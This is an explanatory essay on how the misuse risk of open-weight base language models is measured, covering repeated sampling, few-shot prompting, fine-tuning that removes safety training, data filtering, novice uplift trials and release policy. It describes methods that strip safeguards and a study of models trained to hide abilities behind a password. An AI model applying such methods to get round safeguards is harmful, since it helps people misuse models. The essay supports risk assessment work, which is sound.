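An attack success rate measures S(e), the share of harmful requests that have produced a usable answer by the time the attacker has spent effort e, at a single value of e. Which of two models scores higher can depend on that value. For example, suppose that model A gives usable answers to 30 of 100 harmful requests asked plainly and to 35 after a day's work on the prompt, while model B goes from 2 to 90. A test with plain requests would rank A as the more dangerous model, which is right only if attackers stop after asking plainly.

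Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found such a crossing with two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1 mini, a chat model. The method with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate by 15 attempts.

### The arithmetic of trying again

The number of attempts is the easiest part of the effort to calculate with. If one attempt gives a usable answer with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

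1 − (1 − p)^k

The invented base model from earlier gave usable answers to 18% of harmful requests. If each attempt independently has an 18% chance of success, 25 attempts produce at least one usable answer about 99% of the time. At a 2% chance, they do so about 40% of the time. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs 16 attempts at the 18% rate and 149 at the 2% rate, so even the lower rate offers little protection if attempts take little effort.

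Attempts are independent if the program draws each output afresh from the same model and prompt. They aren't under greedy decoding, which returns the same text every time, so 25 attempts give the same result as one. The larger problem is that p differs between requests, while a published rate is an average. If 100 requests average 2% because ten of them have a 20% chance and the other 90 have none, then 25 attempts succeed on about 10% of the requests, while the formula gives 40%. Putting an average rate into the formula gives an upper limit, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises less and less steeply as p grows.

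The overestimate can be very large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave harmless mathematics and programming problems to a range of models, including base models, and sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem. Gemma 2B solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, instead of the 86% the formula gives. Pythia 160M went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems, where the formula gives practically 100%. Some of that 57% is probably luck, since an answer needed only the right final result to count as correct. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code, which more sampling can't fix.

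Feng, Liu and colleagues describe the differences between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that still have no success after N attempts is then, for large N, about

Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α sets how fast repetition pays off. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero. For a simulation, the researchers chose α = 0.4 and β = 4, which makes the average chance 9.1%. The table compares the exact version of their formula with the plain one.

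| Attempts | Every request has a 9.1% chance | Chances vary (α = 0.4, β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 25 | 91% | 56% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% |

With α = 0.4, each halving of the remaining failures takes nearly six times as many attempts. Using the fitted model and 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive estimate. They caution that the fitted values would change with a different set of requests. Their method needs the number of successes for each request, which testers of base models can record without extra work when they sample several times.

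Wallace and colleagues used a different correction. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight chat model from OpenAI, on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. To allow for retries that fail in similar ways, they raised the number of attempts to a power, here called γ:

1 − (1 − p)^(k^γ)

If γ were 0.5, 25 attempts would count as 5 independent ones, and a p of 0.18 would give a 63% chance of at least one success instead of 99%. The researchers estimated from their fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set. They think a well-resourced group could make that many attempts offline, for example when searching published code for weaknesses. Against a live system, hundreds of failures would probably reveal the attacker.

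### Someone has to recognise the right answer

The formula gives the chance that at least one output is usable, but the attacker still has to find it. Brown and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of problems with at least one correct output and "precision" for the ability to pick that output out. They measured both on mathematics problems with the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, but accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% when they chose one final answer by majority vote or with a reward model. Programming tasks with automatic tests don't have this problem, because a program can check every output.

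Anyone can discard a base model's digressions and refusals at a glance, which would leave 30 of the invented model's 100 outputs, 18 of them usable. If the other 12 are wrong in ways the attacker can't detect, choosing one of the 30 at random succeeds 60% of the time. More attempts make it nearly certain that some outputs will remain after this sorting, but they don't raise this success rate.

Any estimate of the effort should therefore include checking the answers. A specialist can spot a wrong answer but needs the model's help least, while a novice may have to test each answer in practice, which takes time and materials and may attract attention. Generating the answers costs very little by comparison. In 2024, Brown and colleagues paid $0.0072 per attempt for an open-weight chat model on a set of real software problems, so 25 attempts cost 18 cents.

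### From a plain question to light retraining

A plain question costs nothing beyond typing it, but a base model often goes off task in reply.

A few-shot prompt needs a few worked examples. Wang and colleagues used about three in their tests, and the whole URIAL prompt is about 1,000 tokens. The longer prompt means each answer takes slightly more compute to generate, though software that stores the processed prompt can avoid much of the extra compute. Wang and colleagues claim that the method needs no specialised knowledge or training and that almost anyone could use it. They base this on how short the prompt is, and the experiments they describe included no novices. The researchers wrote their examples by hand to a set of guidelines and compared several versions, so producing the first working prompt took skill and time that copying it wouldn't.

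Light fine-tuning, a short run of further training, needs examples and a machine that can train the model. Dombrowski and colleagues used 51 harmful examples to remove the safety training of chat models. Their toolkit can retrain models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight high-end GPUs. Such a machine is expensive to buy, but the attacker needs it only briefly.

The best evidence on retraining that includes base models comes from Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, including base models, chat models and chat models with added defences. They applied nine kinds of tampering, most of which change the weights by further training. For each pair of model and method, they ran an automatic search over 40 combinations of settings. They then kept the most harmful result, measured by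 StrongREJECT, that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, by no more than a tenth.

The limit on lost ability matters because without it, the search found settings that made Qwen3 8B look very harmful while its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged would comply with any request but give little useful help.

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence all scored 0.86 to 0.90. Each score is the highest of 360 results, so chance variation in the scoring inflates it somewhat. An average over the harmful methods, which should be less sensitive to one lucky result, was still 0.82 to 0.85 for the same undefended models.

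The base version of Mistral 7B most clearly shows how far a plain test can mislead. Before any tampering, it scored 0.31 and the chat version scored 0.64. The researchers read the outputs and attributed the difference to the base model's poor instruction-following. After tampering through a short retraining, the base model scored at least 0.86, so taking 0.31 as a measure of its safety would have missed nearly two-thirds of what the retraining could bring out.

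However, that comparison measures retraining against the untampered model, not against the best available prompt. Wang and colleagues compared worked examples with retraining, but their scores rewarded well-written refusals and the retrained models were chat versions. Their results suggest that a good prompt closes much of the gap for ordinary question-and-answer requests, but don't show that it recovers everything training would. A fair test would compare worked examples with retraining on the same base model and score both with the same judge.

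Base models weren't consistently easier or harder to tamper with than their chat versions. Averaged over the harmful methods, Qwen3 4B scored 0.84 as a base model and 0.76 as a chat model, and other sizes of Qwen3 followed the same pattern. Among the Llama 3 models, the chat versions were more harmful, most clearly at 1 billion parameters, apparently because they wrote better answers. Hossain and colleagues base that explanation on the judge's sub-scores and a manual scan of outputs, so it is less well supported than the scores.

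Prompting can also miss an ability. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide some abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the abilities without it. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered them fully. Greenblatt and Roger warn that this may fail when nobody can supply such demonstrations, for instance when the model is better at the task than the people demonstrating it. An attacker without expertise has a similar problem, because he can't write good examples of work he doesn't know how to do.

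### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find the most harm that anyone could get from the model. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, software for large reinforcement-learning runs, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train this one much further.

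Training that rewarded compliance cut the model's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% and left its general ability intact. Researchers then trained the model on biology with a web browser, and separately on security challenges. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

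The security results barely changed. The released model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the gains on professional challenges were within the margin of error. Three other ways of raising the score each added at most four percentage points. Without hints, every model failed every exercise in a simulated network. The researchers attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, rather than missing security knowledge.

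Asking the released model directly greatly understated its abilities in biology, mostly because of refusals and the browsing tool, but understated them very little in security. These results were measured, but by a team at the company that wanted to release the model. The team didn't retrain the rival open models, and it acknowledges that stronger data or tools might have brought out more. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the retrained model didn't reach the company's "High" risk level in either field.

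The study used gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already put through extensive reinforcement learning, so the researchers expected little general improvement from more of it. A base model has had none of that training and has more to gain from it. Someone starting from base weights would have to do much of that training themselves or settle for a weaker assistant.

### Making the model ignorant

Retraining can easily change whether a model complies, but adding knowledge the model lacks takes much more retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that were effectively base models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens without formal instruction tuning, although the last 50 billion tokens included some instruction data. For some models, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter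 removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A more selective filter, which uses a small classifier to review flagged documents, would have taken less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The team then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps. This took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models withstood this training better than models with the best existing protections added after pretraining. Earlier work had undone those protections in a few hundred steps or fewer. The filtering had no visible effect on unrelated abilities.

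O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 34 GPU-hours is little compute, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They believe the training data would be the bottleneck. Creating the WMDP tests and datasets, from which the text came, reportedly cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But they say the relationship between the effort of building such a dataset and its effect is not well understood, so the data bottleneck is a plausible guess that has not been measured.

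Their results also show a weakness in WMDP, the usual knowledge test. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on its biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model can gain points by learning how the questions are built. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that doesn't show the options. The Safety Gap Toolkit also used WMDP to measure Llama 3's accuracy, so its figures are probably somewhat inflated for the same reason.

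*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures the attacker's effort more directly, as the amount of retraining a protected model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Medical text is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and text prediction is a suitable test for models with no chat training. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on data with whole documents filtered out needed 1.5 times as many retraining tokens as one that had gone through unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge after the fact). A model trained on data with individual tokens filtered out needed 13 times as many as the unlearned model. The gap between unlearning and filtering widened with model size. Under every protection, larger models also needed less retraining relative to the compute used for pretraining.

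Partial filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data. Its o4-mini model, which had no such cut, performed about the same on biology tests after the same training to stop refusals. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison gives no sign that halving the data made the knowledge harder to get.

Defences that aim to keep a model refusing fared worse than filtering. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models, including the base version of Llama 3 8B, and none withstood the full set of attacks without making the model less capable. Results for one defence, Booster, depended heavily on the attacker's budget, so testing it at only one budget would have been misleading. They tuned it against a weakened attack of at most 64 training steps in which 2% of the data was harmful. On Qwen3 8B, it cut the harm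 score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, every defended model they tuned this way scored 0.82 or more.

Filtering also does less to prevent compliance itself. O'Brien and colleagues retested models from the safety pretraining project, whose developers had removed or rewritten harmful text in general. These models didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones, and few-shot prompts still worked on them. The researchers suspect that removing documents can stop a model from explaining a technical process, which requires precise facts, but not from being rude or trying to comply, which doesn't. Their own filtered models could also answer questions about dangerous topics well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a second kind of protection blocked this, but combining such passages with further training defeated every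 defence they tried. However, the attacker must already have the right passage, so the model adds less than it would if it supplied the information itself.

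## What does this mean for releasing base weights?

A developer that has trained a family of models can publish the base version, the chat version, both or neither. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can't call back weights that people have downloaded. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, which publishes its own open-weight models.

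### The argument for caution

Wang and colleagues end their study by calling for urgent attention to the security of base models. Their reasoning, spelled out, runs as follows.

1. A base model's trouble with instructions is a weak safeguard against misuse.
2. A user can overcome that trouble with little effort.
3. Once a user has done so, the base model behaves much like an instruction-following model that never had safety training.
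4. Releasing a base model therefore calls for as much caution as releasing an instruction-following model without safety training.

There is good evidence that clumsiness is a weak safeguard. In the tampering tests of the previous section, a short retraining nearly tripled the harm score of Mistral 7B's base version. Some newer base models also refuse most plain requests, a protection the argument leaves out. But refusal rates vary widely with the prompt, as Pythia's did, so a developer can't rely on those refusals either.

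Whether misusing a base model takes little effort depends on who is trying. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse open weights into ordinary users, who rely on published tools; skilled developers with one machine; professional teams; and groups with nearly the resources of the model's developer. The claim that almost anyone can misuse a base model concerns ordinary users, but researchers wrote the successful prompts. The claim is plausible because ordinary users can copy the prompts of more skilled groups and use weights those groups have stripped of safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar picture, in which many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards and the concern is a small number of highly motivated people.

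The claim that a prompted base model behaves like an instruction-following one is the weakest of the three. It is roughly right for single questions, but the scores of GPT-4's base version on follow-up questions showed a large gap in longer conversations. Somebody working towards a harmful goal over several weeks would have many follow-up questions. Light retraining closes much of the gap, with retrained base models scoring about as high for harm as retrained chat models, but it requires a suitable machine and some training examples. Neither prompting nor light retraining supplies the long reinforcement learning that makes recent chat models good at extended tasks.

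Releasing a base model is close to releasing a mediocre assistant with no safety training, and people with modest technical skill can turn it into a better assistant.

### What withholding only the base version would gain

The most direct argument against withholding base weights is that chat weights offer little more protection. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found that removing the safeguards was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost". She considers it within reach of many capable actors.

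If S(e) is again the share of harmful requests that yield a usable answer for effort e, then publishing the base version beside the chat version adds

max(0, S_base(e) − S_chat(e))

at that level of effort. The tampering tests give a rough idea of its size, with harm scores standing in for S. Averaged over the harmful methods, the base version of Qwen3 4B adds 0.08 to the chat version's 0.76. Among the Llama 3 models the chat versions scored higher, so the base versions add nothing. At the other end of the scale, where a person only types a question, Mistral's base version was the less harmful of the two and again adds nothing.

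That leaves people who can copy a prompt but can't retrain a model. The base version could matter to them unless someone has already uploaded an "uncensored" copy of the chat version, which usually happens with popular models.

The reply holds only as long as safety training on chat weights stays easy to remove. If a developer built safeguards that survived retraining, releasing the base weights as well would let attackers avoid those safeguards by starting from the base version. Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will build such safeguards. Filtering dangerous documents out of the pretraining data avoids this problem, because the base and chat versions both inherit the gap in knowledge.

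The reply also gives no reason to publish chat weights. Someone who thinks stripped chat models are too dangerous could accept all of it and conclude that the developer should publish neither version. It also doesn't apply when a developer hosts its chat model and publishes only the base weights. The question then is what the base weights add to everything else available.

### Added risk over other sources

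In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess the "marginal risk" of open models, meaning how much they raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, web search and other existing tools already allow. An open model that writes out facts available on Wikipedia adds little risk, even if the facts look dangerous in a transcript.

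Their framework has six steps, borrowed from threat modelling in computer security. They applied it to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The table applies the steps to the misuse study of base models, which appeared later.

| Step | What Wang and colleagues provide |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat, the attacker and the attacker's resources | Eight categories of harmful request, and the claim that almost anyone could be the attacker |
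| Describe the risk that exists without open models | Other ways of misusing language models, but not the current level of fraud, malware and so on |
| Describe existing defences | Nothing on defences outside the model |
| Show the added risk | A comparison with maliciously retrained chat models, but none with web search |
| Ask how easily defenders can adapt | A list of what a defence inside the model should achieve |
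| State uncertainties and assumptions | A note that the results may not extend to newer and larger models |

Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show on its own that open models have made society less safe. The study of base models shows that they can produce harmful answers, but it isn't meant to show that those answers are hard to get elsewhere.

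Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for tools that find software vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders can use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. The added risk from releasing a base language model probably also depends on the kind of misuse. For example, a base model adds little to the risk from abusive text, since people produce plenty of it unaided.

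The biological risk added by releasing a model's weights depends largely on which other open models exist. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and that other leading open models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's, did about as well. Releasing one more model of that strength therefore adds little risk, but together the open models had already given anyone with the hardware nearly all of the frontier's ability on those questions.

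Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases even if each one looks acceptable. This is the main weakness of judging each release by what it adds. If every release raises the risk by 5% over the one before, and each developer compares its model only with the latest rival, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases even though each release passed its developer's test. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

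Kapoor and colleagues also note that their framework doesn't weigh added risk against added benefit or include the downsides of not releasing a model, and that it can't account for unforeseen dangers. They therefore don't offer it as a complete guide to release decisions.

### What base weights are good for

Wang and colleagues argue that base models are dangerous but still want them to stay open, for two reasons. A company that starts from base weights saves the cost of pretraining and can adapt the model more freely. Training a model to be helpful and safe also takes a lot of resources, and researchers need open base models to improve the training methods.

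Kapoor and colleagues note that pretraining the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million GPU-hours, or about $6 million at early 2024 prices. They also describe research that safety training obstructs, such as a study that used models without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including toxic speech.

Research is a stronger reason to release base weights than adaptation. A company that wants a customer-service model can usually retrain chat weights, but a researcher studying what safety training does needs the model from before that training. Most of the evidence on whether base models refuse, and on what midtraining adds, exists because developers published both the base and chat versions or several checkpoints.

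A developer can support much of the research without releasing the weights to everyone. Tse and colleagues recommend considering access for vetted researchers and auditors, controlled downloads for approved users, and staged release. But someone has to do the vetting, and researchers without an institution behind them tend to miss out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some models might allow acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hold back open science or concentrate power.

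Wang and colleagues hope to avoid the trade-off with a defence that blocks misuse relying on worked examples, preserves output quality and changes the base model very little. Anyone with the weights can remove an added filter, so the defence would have to be built into the weights and survive retraining, which existing methods don't.

### From an answer to a result in the laboratory

All the rates so far measure what a model writes. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path to a biological attack, because the attacker still has to obtain materials and then build, test and release something.

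The best evidence on the later steps is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

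The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

This is weak reassurance because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the model either lowering a novice's chances of success or more than doubling them.

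Other results suggest that models may help modestly. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without (P = 0.059). The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

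Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have recognised wrong answers or known what to ask next. The difficulty of checking answers also limits repeated sampling. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. According to its chart, models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. If that is right, the same trial could have a different result today.

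Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that relying on people's lack of lab experience is a weak security strategy.

Results are very different for tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had just 57 participants, and they knew which group they were in, but the effect is too large for these limitations to explain much of it. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

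Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models, despite the safeguards. Releasing a base model that never refuses therefore adds less risk for this sort of information, because hosted chat models seldom refuse to give it.

The trial and the computer tasks can both be right. Extend the earlier product of accuracy and compliance by a third factor u, the chance that the user can act on a correct answer:

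compliance × accuracy × u

If a model complies with 80% of requests and is right 80% of the time, and 5% of novices can carry out the work (u = 5%), the product of the three is 3.2%. Removing every refusal raises it only to 4%. If u is 50%, as it might be for a task done entirely at a keyboard, removing every refusal raises the product from 32% to 40%. These numbers are invented, and u isn't fixed, since a better model can also explain how to do the work. But they show why a rise in compliance matters more for software and fraud than for laboratory work.

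Neither study included a base model. Hosted chat models handle long conversations better than a base model prompted with a few worked examples, so a base model of the same date would probably have helped the laboratory novices no more than the chat models did. That inference applies to models from mid-2025, but Guerra's team has since found open-weight models quite comparable to frontier ones. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading their result as a worst case.

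A large laboratory effect doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial result, in which models made novices five times as successful, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody can test this judgement, but a doubling would be very serious.

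### What developers publish and test

Developers differ in whether they release base weights, and some companies release them for only some of their models. The Olmo 3 team publishes every checkpoint, and Arcee published two base versions of its Trinity model. Alibaba published base versions of the smaller Qwen3 models but not of the 32-billion-parameter one. OpenAI released gpt-oss only as a finished chat model. It has let some outside researchers use the base version of GPT-4 but has not published it.

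Developers who test what a model can do without its safeguards usually start from the chat version. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes removing the refusals from every release candidate in a family of fully open multilingual models, testing the stripped copies and giving outside evaluators access to them. The aim is to measure what the model can do separately from what it is inclined to do, and one risk that is both likely and severe is enough to block a release. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss had the same purpose. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in a controlled setting, then widened access, and published the weights last.

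Testing a stripped chat model tends to cover the base checkpoint too, because the chat model already follows instructions and so is in most respects a harder test. The Qwen3 models are an exception, since the retrained base version did slightly more harm. Tse and colleagues' framework calls for the remaining risk to be acceptable for "the base model" and for modified copies, but "base model" there seems to mean the model as released, so the framework contains no separate instruction for pretraining checkpoints.

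Many companies have published less than this. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (FAR.AI, 2025) calls for AI companies to report dangerous abilities both before and after they add safeguards. Results from before show which of these abilities an attacker could use if the safeguards failed, and results from after show whether the safeguards work. Of the companies it reviewed, OpenAI had reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported only tests on versions that seldom refuse, and Google had reported only tests on the finished Gemini 1.5. Among companies that release open weights, Meta had given a one-sentence assurance about Llama 3.1 405B, Alibaba had published only basic results for the finished Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation of R1.

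FAR.AI tested four hosted models, including o1 and GPT-4o, which both answered 70 to 75% of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report of knowledge scores alone wouldn't have shown this difference.

A developer could misapply this advice by testing the base checkpoint, which seems the natural choice because it comes from before the safeguards were added. Given plain requests, the base model would go off task and score low, and the developer would publish a reassuring figure for its least protected model. The test before safeguards needs a version that answers what it is asked. The developer can get one by giving the base model worked examples, lightly retraining it, or removing refusals from the chat model.

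### What the law asks

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues noted that the EU's AI Act would partly exempt open models. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publicly releases a model's weights under a free and open licence does not have to document the model or inform those companies.

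That exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can use to show compliance. Its safety chapter applies only to these models. Signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities as well as realistic misusers could, so testing a base model with plain questions alone would not be enough.

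Few of the base models in this literature come near the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 7% of the threshold.

The Act doesn't mention base versions by name. It defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, and gives self-supervised training, the method used in pretraining, as a typical case. The definition doesn't require a model to follow instructions. The few-shot results also make it hard to argue that a base model isn't competent at anything because it answers a question with more questions. The Commission's guidelines treat a large pretraining run and the provider's later training as stages of a single model's life, so a base version published beside its chat version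 most plausibly falls under the same duties. Under that reading, the provider doesn't have to test the two versions separately.

The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For published weights, that would stop downloads from the provider but would not remove existing copies.
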